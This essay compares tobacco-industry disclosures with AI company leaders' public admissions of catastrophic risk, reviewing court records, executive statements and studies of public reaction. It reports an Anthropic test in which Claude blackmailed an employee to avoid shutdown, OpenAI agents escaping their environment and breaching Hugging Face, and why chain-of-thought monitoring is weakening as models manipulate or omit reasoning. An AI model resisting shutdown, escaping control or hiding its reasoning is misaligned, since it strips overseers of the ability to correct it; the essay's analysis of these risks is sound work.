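# Can exposure discredit AI companies whose leaders already admit catastrophic risk?

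## What did tobacco companies hide, and why did the hiding matter?

For more than forty years, the large American cigarette companies told the public that nobody had proved smoking harmful, while their own scientists and executives accepted that it was harmful. Lawsuits and leaks exposed millions of pages of internal papers, most of them in the 1990s, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived smokers for half a century. People have looked for similar cases ever since. Soon after the ruling, the journalist Chris Mooney wondered in *Seven Days to Go* whether a court would condemn fossil fuel companies in the same way.

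AI fits the tobacco pattern awkwardly because leaders of several frontier AI companies (the firms that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) already say publicly that their technology could kill everyone. If a court released memos showing that they believed this, it is unclear what anyone would learn.

Disclosure here means the release of facts that a company had kept to itself, whether through a court order, a law, a leak or the company's own choice. The concealment gap is the difference between what a company privately knows about a danger and what it tells the public. Delegitimization is the process by which people stop accepting an activity as normal business and come to think it should not continue in its present form. An activity can be delegitimized without being abolished, as with cigarettes, which companies still sell legally and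 at a profit. Disclosure can close a concealment gap without delegitimizing the activity.

### From the Frank Statement to the private memos

The industry settled on its public position in the winter of 1953–54. Widely publicized experiments on mice had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the heads of the biggest tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a reply, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. They agreed that none of them would sell its brand as safer than the others. *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit appeal ruling that upheld most of the case against the companies, quotes the firm's planning memorandum, which ruled out any claim that a filter or a way of toasting tobacco made a brand less likely to cause "you-know-what".

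On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement. According to *Jan. 4, 1954*, an archive note that reprints the text, it ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at some 43 million Americans. The signers declared that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that "the products we make are not injurious to health". They called their customers' health a responsibility above every other consideration in their business. They also promised to pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, to be led by a scientist of national repute. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building.

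In 1954 the companies were not yet denying settled science. In the trial judgment, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) dated the scientific consensus to the 1964 report of the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health. But she also found that the companies recognized the growing evidence internally before 1964 while campaigning against it in public. The gap between their private views and public statements therefore opened early, and it widened as the evidence grew stronger because they changed their views but not their statements.

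William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he never spoke to a scientist there who denied that smoking causes disease. The company had hired him in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, which he took as an acknowledgement that smoking was harmful. The head of public relations at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, also warned its president that somebody might find the industry to be "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

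### One memo and one piece of testimony

The clearest comparison of tobacco companies' private and public statements concerns nicotine. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, a large manufacturer, wrote in a confidential memorandum, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994, when the chief executives of the seven largest American tobacco companies testified before Congress, Brown & Williamson's Thomas Sandefur said, "I do not believe that nicotine is addictive." *Trust Us*, Hammond and Rowell's compilation of industry papers for two anti-smoking groups, includes both remarks.

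The two statements were made thirty-one years apart, and Sandefur spoke only of his own belief, so they do not by themselves prove that he lied. The companies made a similar objection on appeal, arguing that a corporation cannot intend to deceive merely because one employee knew a fact and another denied it. The D.C. Circuit shared their doubts about piecing together a "collective" intent from scattered employees, but it accepted an inference with much the same effect. If a company's research establishes that smoking is addictive, its internal memoranda acknowledge the result, and its chief executive or someone of similar rank publicly says the opposite, a court may infer that the speaker meant to deceive, even without proof that he received the memoranda.

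The companies also argued that the dispute was only about the meaning of "addiction". Scientists had changed their definition over the years, and the industry said it had simply kept to an older, narrower one. That defence might have worked if the companies had denied only "addiction". But their representatives had also testified that nicotine caused no "dependence", and a 1982 Tobacco Institute press release compared smokers' attachment to smoking with a fondness for tennis, jogging or hamburgers.

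The companies had a legal reason to keep denying that nicotine was addictive. Hammond and Rowell reprint a 1980 Tobacco Institute document that reads, "We can't defend continued smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'". When a sick smoker sued, the companies said that he had chosen to smoke, and admitting that nicotine was addictive would have taken away that defense. The denial also harmed smokers, since knowing that quitting is hard helps people decide whether to start, or whether to put off quitting for another year. The D.C. Circuit held that a reasonable buyer would think such facts important, and it rejected the companies' argument that the public had known the dangers all along.

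### How the papers came out

In 1994, the year of the testimony, journalists and Congress received leaked copies of Brown & Williamson documents that a paralegal had taken from an outside law firm. Many more documents came out through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. States had begun to sue the companies over the cost of treating smokers under public health insurance. Florida, for example, sued over Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. In 1998 the companies signed a Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states and the District of Columbia, having settled separately with the other four states. Philip Morris publicly acknowledged the medical consensus in 1999.

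The Department of Justice filed its own suit on 22 September 1999 against nine manufacturers and two trade bodies, using the federal racketeering statute, which Congress wrote with organized crime in mind. The trial began in 2004 and lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reports that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public". The judge found that they had falsely denied that smoking causes disease, that it is addictive, that they controlled nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted, that they marketed to the young, and that secondhand smoke is harmful. The judge also found that they had misrepresented "light" cigarettes and suppressed research and documents.

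The judgment was narrower than the popular version suggests. The judge did not count six instances of testimony to Congress as fraudulent acts, because the constitutional right to petition the government protected them. So the most famous kind of denial, the kind Sandefur made, was not an offence in itself. The government also failed to prove that the companies had deliberately held back safer cigarettes. And the judge ordered nothing against Liggett, which had broken with the other manufacturers by admitting that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, restricting its advertising and helping the government against them.

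The penalties were light. An appeal ruling during the trial had barred the government from taking the companies' past profits, and it never got the $280 billion it had first asked for. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006), the judge ordered the companies to publish corrective statements and to keep their litigation documents public for fifteen years. Mooney noted with disgust that tobacco shares rose on the news. Sebok (2006), in *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry*, wrote that the case had ended "with a whimper, not a bang". After years of appeals, the corrective advertisements first ran in November 2017. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* (Chido-Amajuoyi, Yu and colleagues, 2019) found that about 41 per cent of adults in a national survey the following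 spring recalled seeing them. Any harm the documents did to the industry's standing probably came mostly before the verdict.

### Harm, knowledge, denial and conduct

The tobacco industry papers covered four different things, only some of which were secret.

The harms of smoking were mostly public knowledge. The Surgeon General's report came out in 1964, thirty years before the big releases of company documents. The main exceptions were things the companies understood before outside scientists did. They recognized early that nicotine was addictive, and they knew that smokers who switch to a "light" brand puff more often and inhale more deeply to get their usual nicotine, which also brings in extra tar. For some time they understood this effect of switching better than health officials did, and Farone testified that his supervisors tried to keep the company from acknowledging it.

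Tobacco companies' knowledge of the harm was a separate fact from the harm itself, and they hid it well. Outsiders could suspect that executives did not believe their own advertisements, but they could not show it until they had the companies' internal memos.

The denial, by contrast, was never hidden, since the companies had paid to print it in hundreds of newspapers. In 1970, a reader might have thought the industry was stubborn or honestly unconvinced, but no one who read the memoranda could still think so.

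The companies also hid how they used what they knew. They designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction, and they sold light brands to worried smokers as a reason not to quit. In 1959 an advertising agency sent R.J. Reynolds a study of the smoking habits of high school and college students, and in 1984 the company ran an advertisement titled "We don't advertise to children". The judge wrote that the industry sought "replacement smokers" for those who died or quit. Such conduct would look bad even in a company that had never denied anything.

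In tobacco's case all four appeared together, often in the same set of documents, so the history is poor evidence of which of them turned people against the industry.

### The argument from admission

The argument that AI companies are safe from this sort of exposure has four steps. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction, including through loss of control over AI systems.

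1. Exposure discredited tobacco companies because their documents contradicted their denials.
2. The leaders of AI companies state the danger openly.
3. So documents showing that they knew of the danger would contradict nothing.
4. So exposure cannot discredit them.

Step 1 contains two causal claims. The first is that the release of the papers lowered the industry's standing more than the health evidence and annoyance at other people's smoke would have done alone. The second is that the contradiction in the papers caused this damage, rather than the addiction engineering or the pursuit of teenagers. Even if both claims are true, the conclusion follows only if contradiction is the only way exposure can discredit a company. If there are other ways, a company with nothing to contradict could still be discredited by one of them.

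The second step depends on what counts as stating the danger openly. An admission is a public statement by a company or an executive that the company's product is or may be dangerous. For the step to hold, admissions would have to commit the company as well as the person who makes them, reach the people whose acceptance matters, including voters, customers and legislators, and be consistent across audiences. An executive who spoke of extinction at a conference while his lobbyists told a committee that the risk was remote would not meet the last condition.

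Step 3 moves from a general admission to a claim about particular documents. A leader who says "this technology could kill everyone" could still conceal many facts, such as a probability written in an internal memo, a safety test that a model failed, or a warning that a manager overruled. Step 3 requires the concealment gap to be small for these details too, so none of them could differ much from what the public already understands. The step also addresses only documents that show what a company knew. Tobacco companies' papers also showed what they did, and a general admission of danger does not obviously cover conduct.

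The last step relies on the strong reading of step 1, and it also assumes that people have heard the admissions and believed them. If most people have never heard the warnings, or take them as boasting about how powerful the product is, then a private memo proving that the speakers meant what they said could still be news to them.

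## What have AI leaders admitted, and what have they left out?

The argument from admission needs AI leaders to have stated the danger openly. Many have, some of them for more than a decade, but they have conceded very different things. An executive who says that AI could end the world has told people almost nothing about his own company. One who says that his engineers are losing the ability to check their newest models has told them a good deal. The more specific an admission is, the less an internal document could add to it, so it helps to sort the statements by how much the speaker concedes:

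1. AI in general could cause a catastrophe.
2. The chance of a catastrophe is some stated figure.
3. The speaker's own models could cause one.
4. The speaker's safeguards are not adequate to prevent one.
5. The speaker's own conduct makes one more likely.

The later items are usually more damaging for the speaker to admit. Anyone can agree that AI in general is dangerous without embarrassing a particular company, but an executive who said that his own conduct raised the risk would be close to admitting wrongdoing. The order is loose, since someone can concede that safeguards are weak without giving a figure.

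### From 2015 to the extinction statement

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned about AI before the company existed. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a newsletter essay that collects technology executives' remarks on AI risk. That June, while helping to found OpenAI, he said that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, quotes a slightly softer version, in which AI will "sort of" lead to the end of the world. Taken literally, both versions mean that he thought this outcome more likely than not. But nobody had yet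 built the technology he was describing, so he was not admitting anything about a product of his own.

The best-known admission came on 30 May 2023, when more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Four of Anthropic's founders also signed, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei. So did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI.

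The signers gave no probability, mentioned no company and did not say that several of them were building the systems they had in mind. Without the list of signatures, the sentence is a warning about AI in general, and readers had to connect it to the signers' own products themselves. Some critics doubted the signers' motive from the start. The linguist Emily Bender called the warning a distraction from practices such as data theft.

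OpenAI went a little further as a company that year. In a post about artificial general intelligence (AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), it promised to proceed as if the risks were "existential". Musk told senators in September 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero", and in 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent. His figures, which the Future of Life Institute records, are for AI from all developers, so they don't show how much of the danger he thought came from xAI.

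### A quieter period

Altman changed his tone in late 2023. "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," he said in an interview that November. In a September 2024 essay, he did not mention extinction, and the only drawback he named was disruption to the job market. In 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable".

Altman's requests to legislators moved in the same direction. In 2023 he urged the Senate to require federal licences and outside audits. When he next testified, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*). He told the senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

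Amodei shifted less. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how well AI could turn out, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Obsolete attributes both men's change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as their companies grew, but allows that their opinions may really have changed.

This quiet spell weakens the argument from admission. If a court released an OpenAI memo from early 2025 that gave a high chance of extinction, Altman could point to what he said in 2015 and 2023 and say that he had told everyone. But the memo would still conflict with what he was telling the public and Congress that spring. A company that was once frank can open a concealment gap later by becoming more optimistic in public than in private. OpenAI narrowed any such gap in November 2025, when it wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic"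 and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down.

### Amodei's comparison with cigarette companies

That same month, Amodei made the tobacco comparison himself. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, he warned that AI companies could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers but did not talk about them or prevent them. He was explaining why Anthropic talks so much about risk, but a company can talk about dangers and still fail to prevent them.

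He also said of Anthropic's own products, "We're thinking about losing control of the model," according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. As an example, his staff told the programme about a deliberately extreme test in which they put Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in charge of an email account at an invented company. The emails showed that the company was about to shut Claude down, and that the one employee who could stop this was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown.

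In this admission, Anthropic volunteered more detail about its own model than anyone at a tobacco company did about nicotine in 1994. It also offered reassurance, saying that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies had resorted to blackmail too, and that Claude no longer did so after some changes. Amodei framed the company as a whole in a similar way. He called the development of AI "an experiment" and described Anthropic, which is itself developing AI, as an attempt to put "bumpers or guardrails on that experiment".

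Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman to make such decisions. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Fortune, 2025). He admitted that he had no mandate, but not that Anthropic's work made a catastrophe more likely.

In January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published a 38-page essay on the risks. "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power," he wrote, doubting that existing institutions were mature enough to wield it. The passive "be handed" leaves out who is handing over the power. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) notes that he also distanced himself from "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024. He insisted that he was optimistic, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

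### The warnings of 2026

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed about regulation in June 2026. Anthropic's Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. OpenAI's Altman went to Washington that month to argue against requiring government approval before release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

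Then, during testing, some of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 29 July he said he supported legislation to slow AI development, which Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) describes as a change of approach. The same week, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development in case that became necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, according to Fortune (2026).

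OpenAI's leaders said much more in September, though they did not all say the same thing. In an interview on 2 September, shortly before the release of a new model, GPT-6 Astra, Altman told Axios (2026), "We are just sailing in unknown waters." He expected the pace of progress on safety to limit future releases. He also said, "I don't want to go too doomer here," and that things had "gone quite well so far". He would not treat the Hugging Face break-in as a single incident from which people could draw all sorts of conclusions. The interview could be quoted to show Altman as either worried or calm.

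Pachocki (2026) was much more specific in *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published on its own website on 6 September. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards, and monitoring means checking whether it does. Publishing the essay on OpenAI's website ties the company to it more closely than an interview would.

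Pachocki also explained why OpenAI's main method of monitoring its models is weakening. The company reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. OpenAI rewards the model for its results and avoids correcting the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's own evaluations showed its ability to rely on this method "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

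This essay concedes more about safeguards than any other statement by a company leader covered here. It is as if a tobacco company's research director had announced in 1963 that the filters were working less well each year. Leaking a memo with the same content would only repeat what OpenAI had already put on its website. But a memo might also contain the evaluation results themselves, which the essay summarizes without giving any numbers.

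Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in the same period of agents that could earn money, buy computing power and spread beyond anyone's control. "A genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act," he wrote. On 9 September the company's global affairs chief called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Three days later Amodei warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, and he and Altman called for a slowdown, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

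### Where the executives stop

By September 2026, company leaders had said publicly that AI could be catastrophic, that their own models might escape control, and that existing safeguards were not good enough. Musk had given a probability, but none of these statements gave a figure for a particular model, which is what a safety engineer would want.

They had not said that their own company's conduct was raising the risk. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closest. He wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve AI systems, because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He then denied that greatly accelerating such research was "the right collective action". So OpenAI is pursuing research that its chief scientist thinks the field as a whole should not greatly accelerate. But he described this as where "the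 current path leads" and did not mention how OpenAI had contributed to that path. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported the contrast between the company's progress and Pachocki's hope for a slowdown.

His best-known sentence is similar. Its subject, "no lab", includes OpenAI but also attributes the failing to every competitor. Executives tend to choose broad subjects like this, such as humanity, society, the race or the industry. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic that week was more blunt and accused both his own employer and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

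The executives may believe that a careful company makes the whole field safer, in which case they would not say that their own companies add to the danger. Whatever the reason for the omission, the public record is thinnest on the companies' conduct, and conduct was among the things that tobacco companies hid.

Outsiders can already check how AI companies act in politics. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Pachocki's essay had suggested third-party auditors as one way to enforce safety standards. The two positions may be compatible, since a company can favour audits and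 still oppose a particular bill, but a voter who read the essay would not expect the lobbying.

### What a risk report adds

A company can be more exact in a risk report, which sets out the dangers of its own models and why it thinks them acceptable, than in an interview or essay. Anthropic published a pilot risk report in October 2025. The company assessed the risk that its released models would, on their own initiative, do something that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and concluded that this risk was very low but not entirely negligible. It published two reviews at the same time, one by an internal team and one by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

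The evidence for such conclusions comes largely from the company's own testing. CBS News reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team stress-tests each new version of Claude to see what damage it could do. The team tests whether the model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and how much the model can do by itself. The blackmail test is a similar experiment.

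A risk report covers a company's own models and safeguards, while most interviews discuss AI in general. But the reports have a built-in bias, because Anthropic would probably hold back a model whose risk it judged unacceptable. Nearly every report on a released model will therefore conclude that the risk is tolerable. The company admits a hazard and claims in the same document to have it under control. Later evidence could contradict the claim of control, even if the admission was frank.

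A company can have good reasons to redact passages that would help an attacker or a competitor, but readers can't tell whether a redacted paragraph contained dangerous instructions or an embarrassing test result. The published text is much more useful if someone independent has read the full version, with enough time and access to challenge it.

Such checking is voluntary and patchy. When CBS interviewed Amodei, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test for safety. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a *Financial Times* report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

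A report written at release also leaves out what goes wrong afterwards. In September 2026, OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue," Ball told Axios, adding that OpenAI was not alone. This precise and damaging admission about a safeguard came from an employee who wanted the policy changed. Without a formal policy, outsiders could not assume they had heard about every accident like the one at Hugging Face.

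### Companies that admit less

OpenAI and Anthropic talk the most about extreme risks, and judging the industry by them would be misleading. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared how eight AI developers discussed these risks, separating official company communications from leaders' remarks.

| Company | Official communications | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regularly raise extreme risks | Regularly raise them |
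| OpenAI | Sometimes raise them | Altman warned strongly, then grew more optimistic |
| Google DeepMind | Rarely raise them | DeepMind's leaders do so regularly in interviews; Google's do not |
| xAI | Do not raise them | Musk has warned since 2014 |
| Meta | Rarely raise them | Argue against the concern |
| DeepSeek | Staff increasingly discuss them | Chief executive rarely speaks in public |
| Z.ai | Do not raise them | Chief executive signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe |
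| Alibaba Cloud | Rarely raise them | Rarely raise them |

The institute is a campaign group, and its comparison predates the warnings of 2026, but it usefully separates what individuals said from what their companies said. At xAI and Google, individuals had issued warnings that the company did not repeat in its own name. A lawyer for either company could say that Musk or Hassabis was giving a personal opinion, and the admission would then do little to protect the company if its own documents were exposed.

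Even a plain warning from an AI leader can easily get lost. In April 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on *60 Minutes* that the downside of AI was that, at some point, "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The programme's narrator explained this as control over disinformation and fake images. By the 2025 international AI summit in Paris, Pichai was saying that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

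Meta's leaders spent years disputing the danger. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg chose "more hysterical". In 2024 he said existential risks might be a subject for later, but that nothing the industry would work on in the next year came close to posing them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the concern "complete B.S." According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Obsolete quotes, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 and asked him to tone down his warnings, because he "didn't want lawmakers and policy makers getting the impression" that Facebook's push into AI would do harm. If Metz is right, Zuckerberg was working behind the scenes to manage public opinion, but that doesn't show he privately believed in the danger. By July 2026 Meta's newer chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had joined the call for the means to slow AI down.

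Microsoft's leaders are divided too. Scott signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and a month later his chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast".

Jensen Huang goes furthest in denying the risk. His company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips that developers use to train large AI models. In 2023 he told a *New Yorker* writer that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, reports that on 10 September 2026 Huang dismissed the latest fears as a way for the cybersecurity business to find customers. Later that month he put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and said the leaders who warned of one were irresponsible, according to Hong (2026), in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*.

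The argument from admission doesn't apply to Nvidia, because Huang has flatly denied the risk. If Nvidia's files held a serious internal estimate that catastrophe was likely, its release would contradict him, as in the tobacco case. This is hypothetical, and Huang may well believe what he says.

Companies' formal documents contain much less about catastrophic risk than their leaders' interviews do. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. It searched each company's annual report, plus other relevant documents from early 2026, for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the top 100, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk.

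That headline figure is weak evidence about AI developers, because the top 100 includes oil producers, banks and food companies. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded when the researchers drew their sample in December 2025. The results are more relevant for the 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose AI models, including Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of them acknowledged that AI can discriminate unfairly, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the danger that AI systems will act against human goals.

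The researchers then compared these acknowledgements with 272 experts' judgements of how severe each risk was. They found no clear relationship (a rank correlation of −0.16, with a margin of error that easily included zero). The experts placed competitive racing, in which developers compromise safety to release AI systems sooner, among the five most severe risks. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged it, although within the year Altman and Amodei were asking for help to slow that race.

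## Do people condemn the harm or the lie?

The history of tobacco can't show whether the harm or the lie turned people against the industry, but an experiment could. Researchers would describe a company whose product kills people, then tell some readers that the company had denied the danger and others that it had admitted the danger. Any difference in condemnation between the two groups would be the effect of the lie. A third group would read about a company with a harmless product, so that researchers could also measure how much condemnation the harm adds.

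Experiments on tobacco and oil companies only partly answer this question. Most add a fact about deception to a message about harm and measure something close to condemnation, such as anger at the company or trust in its lobbyists. Psychologists who study hypocrisy have made cleaner comparisons, but about much smaller wrongs, such as telling lies or downloading music illegally.

### The deleted accusation

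The court-ordered corrective statements originally opened with a ruling that the tobacco companies had "deliberately deceived the American public". The companies got this wording changed on appeal, according to *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements* (Chido-Amajuoyi, Agaku and colleagues, 2020). The versions that ran from 2017 no longer accused the companies of lying. They opened with a notice that a federal court had ordered the companies to make a statement on a topic such as the health effects of smoking, then listed facts. Some of these facts still concerned the companies' conduct, such as their having intentionally designed cigarettes to be more addictive.

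The companies evidently thought the accusation of fraud was worth fighting. This is only weak evidence that the public would have minded the fraud more than the death toll, because a company's lawyers have other reasons to resist admitting it.

Lee, Sanders-Jackson and Tan (2019), in *Effects of Current and Enhanced Tobacco Corrective Messages*, tested the effect of restoring language about deception to the corrective statements. They randomly assigned 803 American smokers to see two of the real statements, two statements with an added line about industry deception, or a third version. Timberlake and Pechmann, in *Broadcast reach and self-reported exposure to court-ordered corrective statements on cigarette harms*, report that the real statements made smokers more inclined to quit and that the versions with deception statements and testimonials made them even more inclined, but they don't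 give effect sizes.

This tobacco experiment comes closer than the others to separating the effect of the lie from the effect of the harm. But the researchers measured intentions to quit and to buy cigarettes rather than condemnation of the industry. A smoker could decide to quit because he no longer trusts what he has heard about cigarettes, without concluding that the industry should not exist in its present form.

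Two other studies measured feelings more directly. In *Correcting Over 50 Years of Tobacco Industry Misinformation*, Smith, Bansal-Travers and colleagues compared competing drafts of the statements before the court had settled the wording. Stronger feelings were reported for the drafts from the Justice Department and the groups that had joined its case, and for one draft written to be emotive, than for the rest. But the drafts differed in so many ways that the effect can't be attributed to the accusation of deceit.

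Kollath-Cattano, Abad-Vivero and colleagues (2014), in *Adult Smokers’ Responses to 'Corrective Statements' Regarding Tobacco Industry Deception*, showed each of 1,404 smokers a statement on one of the five topics. Between 30 and 54 per cent, depending on the topic, said the statement told them something new, and those who did were angrier at the industry. This is a correlation, and people who are easily angered might also be readier to call something news. Still, it is one of the better pieces of evidence for the argument from admission, because if novelty drives the anger, a company that has already told everyone the worst should provoke less of it. But the researchers collected their data in 2013, almost fifty years after the Surgeon General's report, which suggests that facts can be public for decades without reaching many of the people they concern.

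In *The RICO Verdict and Corrective Statements*, Matheny, Stevens and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,010 American adults about their political attitudes in May 2017, six months before the corrective statements appeared. Half read all five statements and ten of the court's findings of fraud and other misconduct before giving their opinions. The other half read the same material afterwards.

These readers learned about the harm and the deceit together, so the design can't separate the two effects, but it does measure their combined effect, which was small. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they disagreed that lawmakers should trust tobacco companies as much as other companies. The average was 3.45 among those who had not yet read the material and 3.74 among those who had, and the share who strongly disagreed was 33 per cent in the first group and 41 per cent in the second. Trust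 in tobacco lobbyists differed by less. The combined score for all seven questions on the companies' influence over lawmakers did not differ reliably between the groups, and neither did the score for twelve tobacco policies. Four of the nineteen questions showed a difference when taken individually, and chance alone would produce about one.

Opinion of the tobacco companies was already so low that it couldn't fall much further. Seventy per cent of all respondents would not have approved of their retirement savings going into tobacco shares, and only 9 per cent thought the companies were now taking responsibility for the harm. The survey took place more than twenty years after the big leaks, so it is weak evidence of how people first react to such revelations.

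The real campaign had even less effect. Berry and Burton found that it had not shifted the antismoking beliefs of smokers or non-smokers, probably partly because few people saw much of it. Timberlake and Pechmann estimate that the television spots reached about 44 per cent of households, which on average saw fewer than one a month. In surveys from 2018 and 2019, 35 per cent of adults recalled the statement on the health effects of smoking. Only 10 per cent recalled the most incriminating of the five statements, on how companies designed cigarettes to deliver nicotine, which was the lowest share for any of them.

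### A trial that separated harm from manipulation

The best tobacco experiment for this question is Australian. In *Tobacco package health warnings about product manipulations*, Brennan, Gascoyne and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,544 smokers to four groups. The control group saw packs of ordinary medicines, such as painkillers. A second group saw cigarette packs with new warnings about diseases caused by smoking. A third saw warnings about how companies alter cigarettes to make the smoke feel less harmful than it is, for instance with tiny filter vents that make it feel smoother or menthol that makes it taste fresh. The fourth saw the same manipulation warnings and a short video.

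Everyone viewed seven warnings at the start and could see one again each day for a week. Eight days after the first survey, 1,414 people took a follow-up. The scores below run from 1 to 5, except in the last row.

| At follow-up | Medicine packs | Harm warnings | Manipulation warnings | Manipulation warnings and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt angry at tobacco companies and deceived by them | 3.00 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 3.44 |
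| Felt worried, uncomfortable or embarrassed | 3.09 | 3.56 | 3.52 | 3.48 |
| Knew that companies alter how smoke feels and tastes | 3.97 | 3.99 | 4.10 | 4.09 |
| Tried to smoke fewer cigarettes that week | 60.0% | 70.9% | 65.7% | 64.0% |

Harm warnings made smokers angrier at the companies, even though the warnings described disease and not the companies' conduct. They raised the anger score by 0.24 points over the control group. Manipulation warnings raised it by 0.42 points, and the difference between the two was statistically reliable. On these figures, harm alone produced more than half of the effect and manipulation added the rest.

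This split is less precise than it looks. The researchers averaged two questions, whether the warnings made people feel angry at tobacco companies and whether they made them feel deceived. People who have just read that a company tricked them will tend to agree that they feel deceived, so part of the extra 0.18 may come from recognizing the deception more than resenting it. The smokers had also heard stories about the industry for decades. Those who had looked only at medicine packs still scored 3.00, the middle of the scale, when asked whether the packs had made them angry at tobacco companies. Some of the anger reported after the harm warnings could therefore have been existing anger about the industry's past lies.

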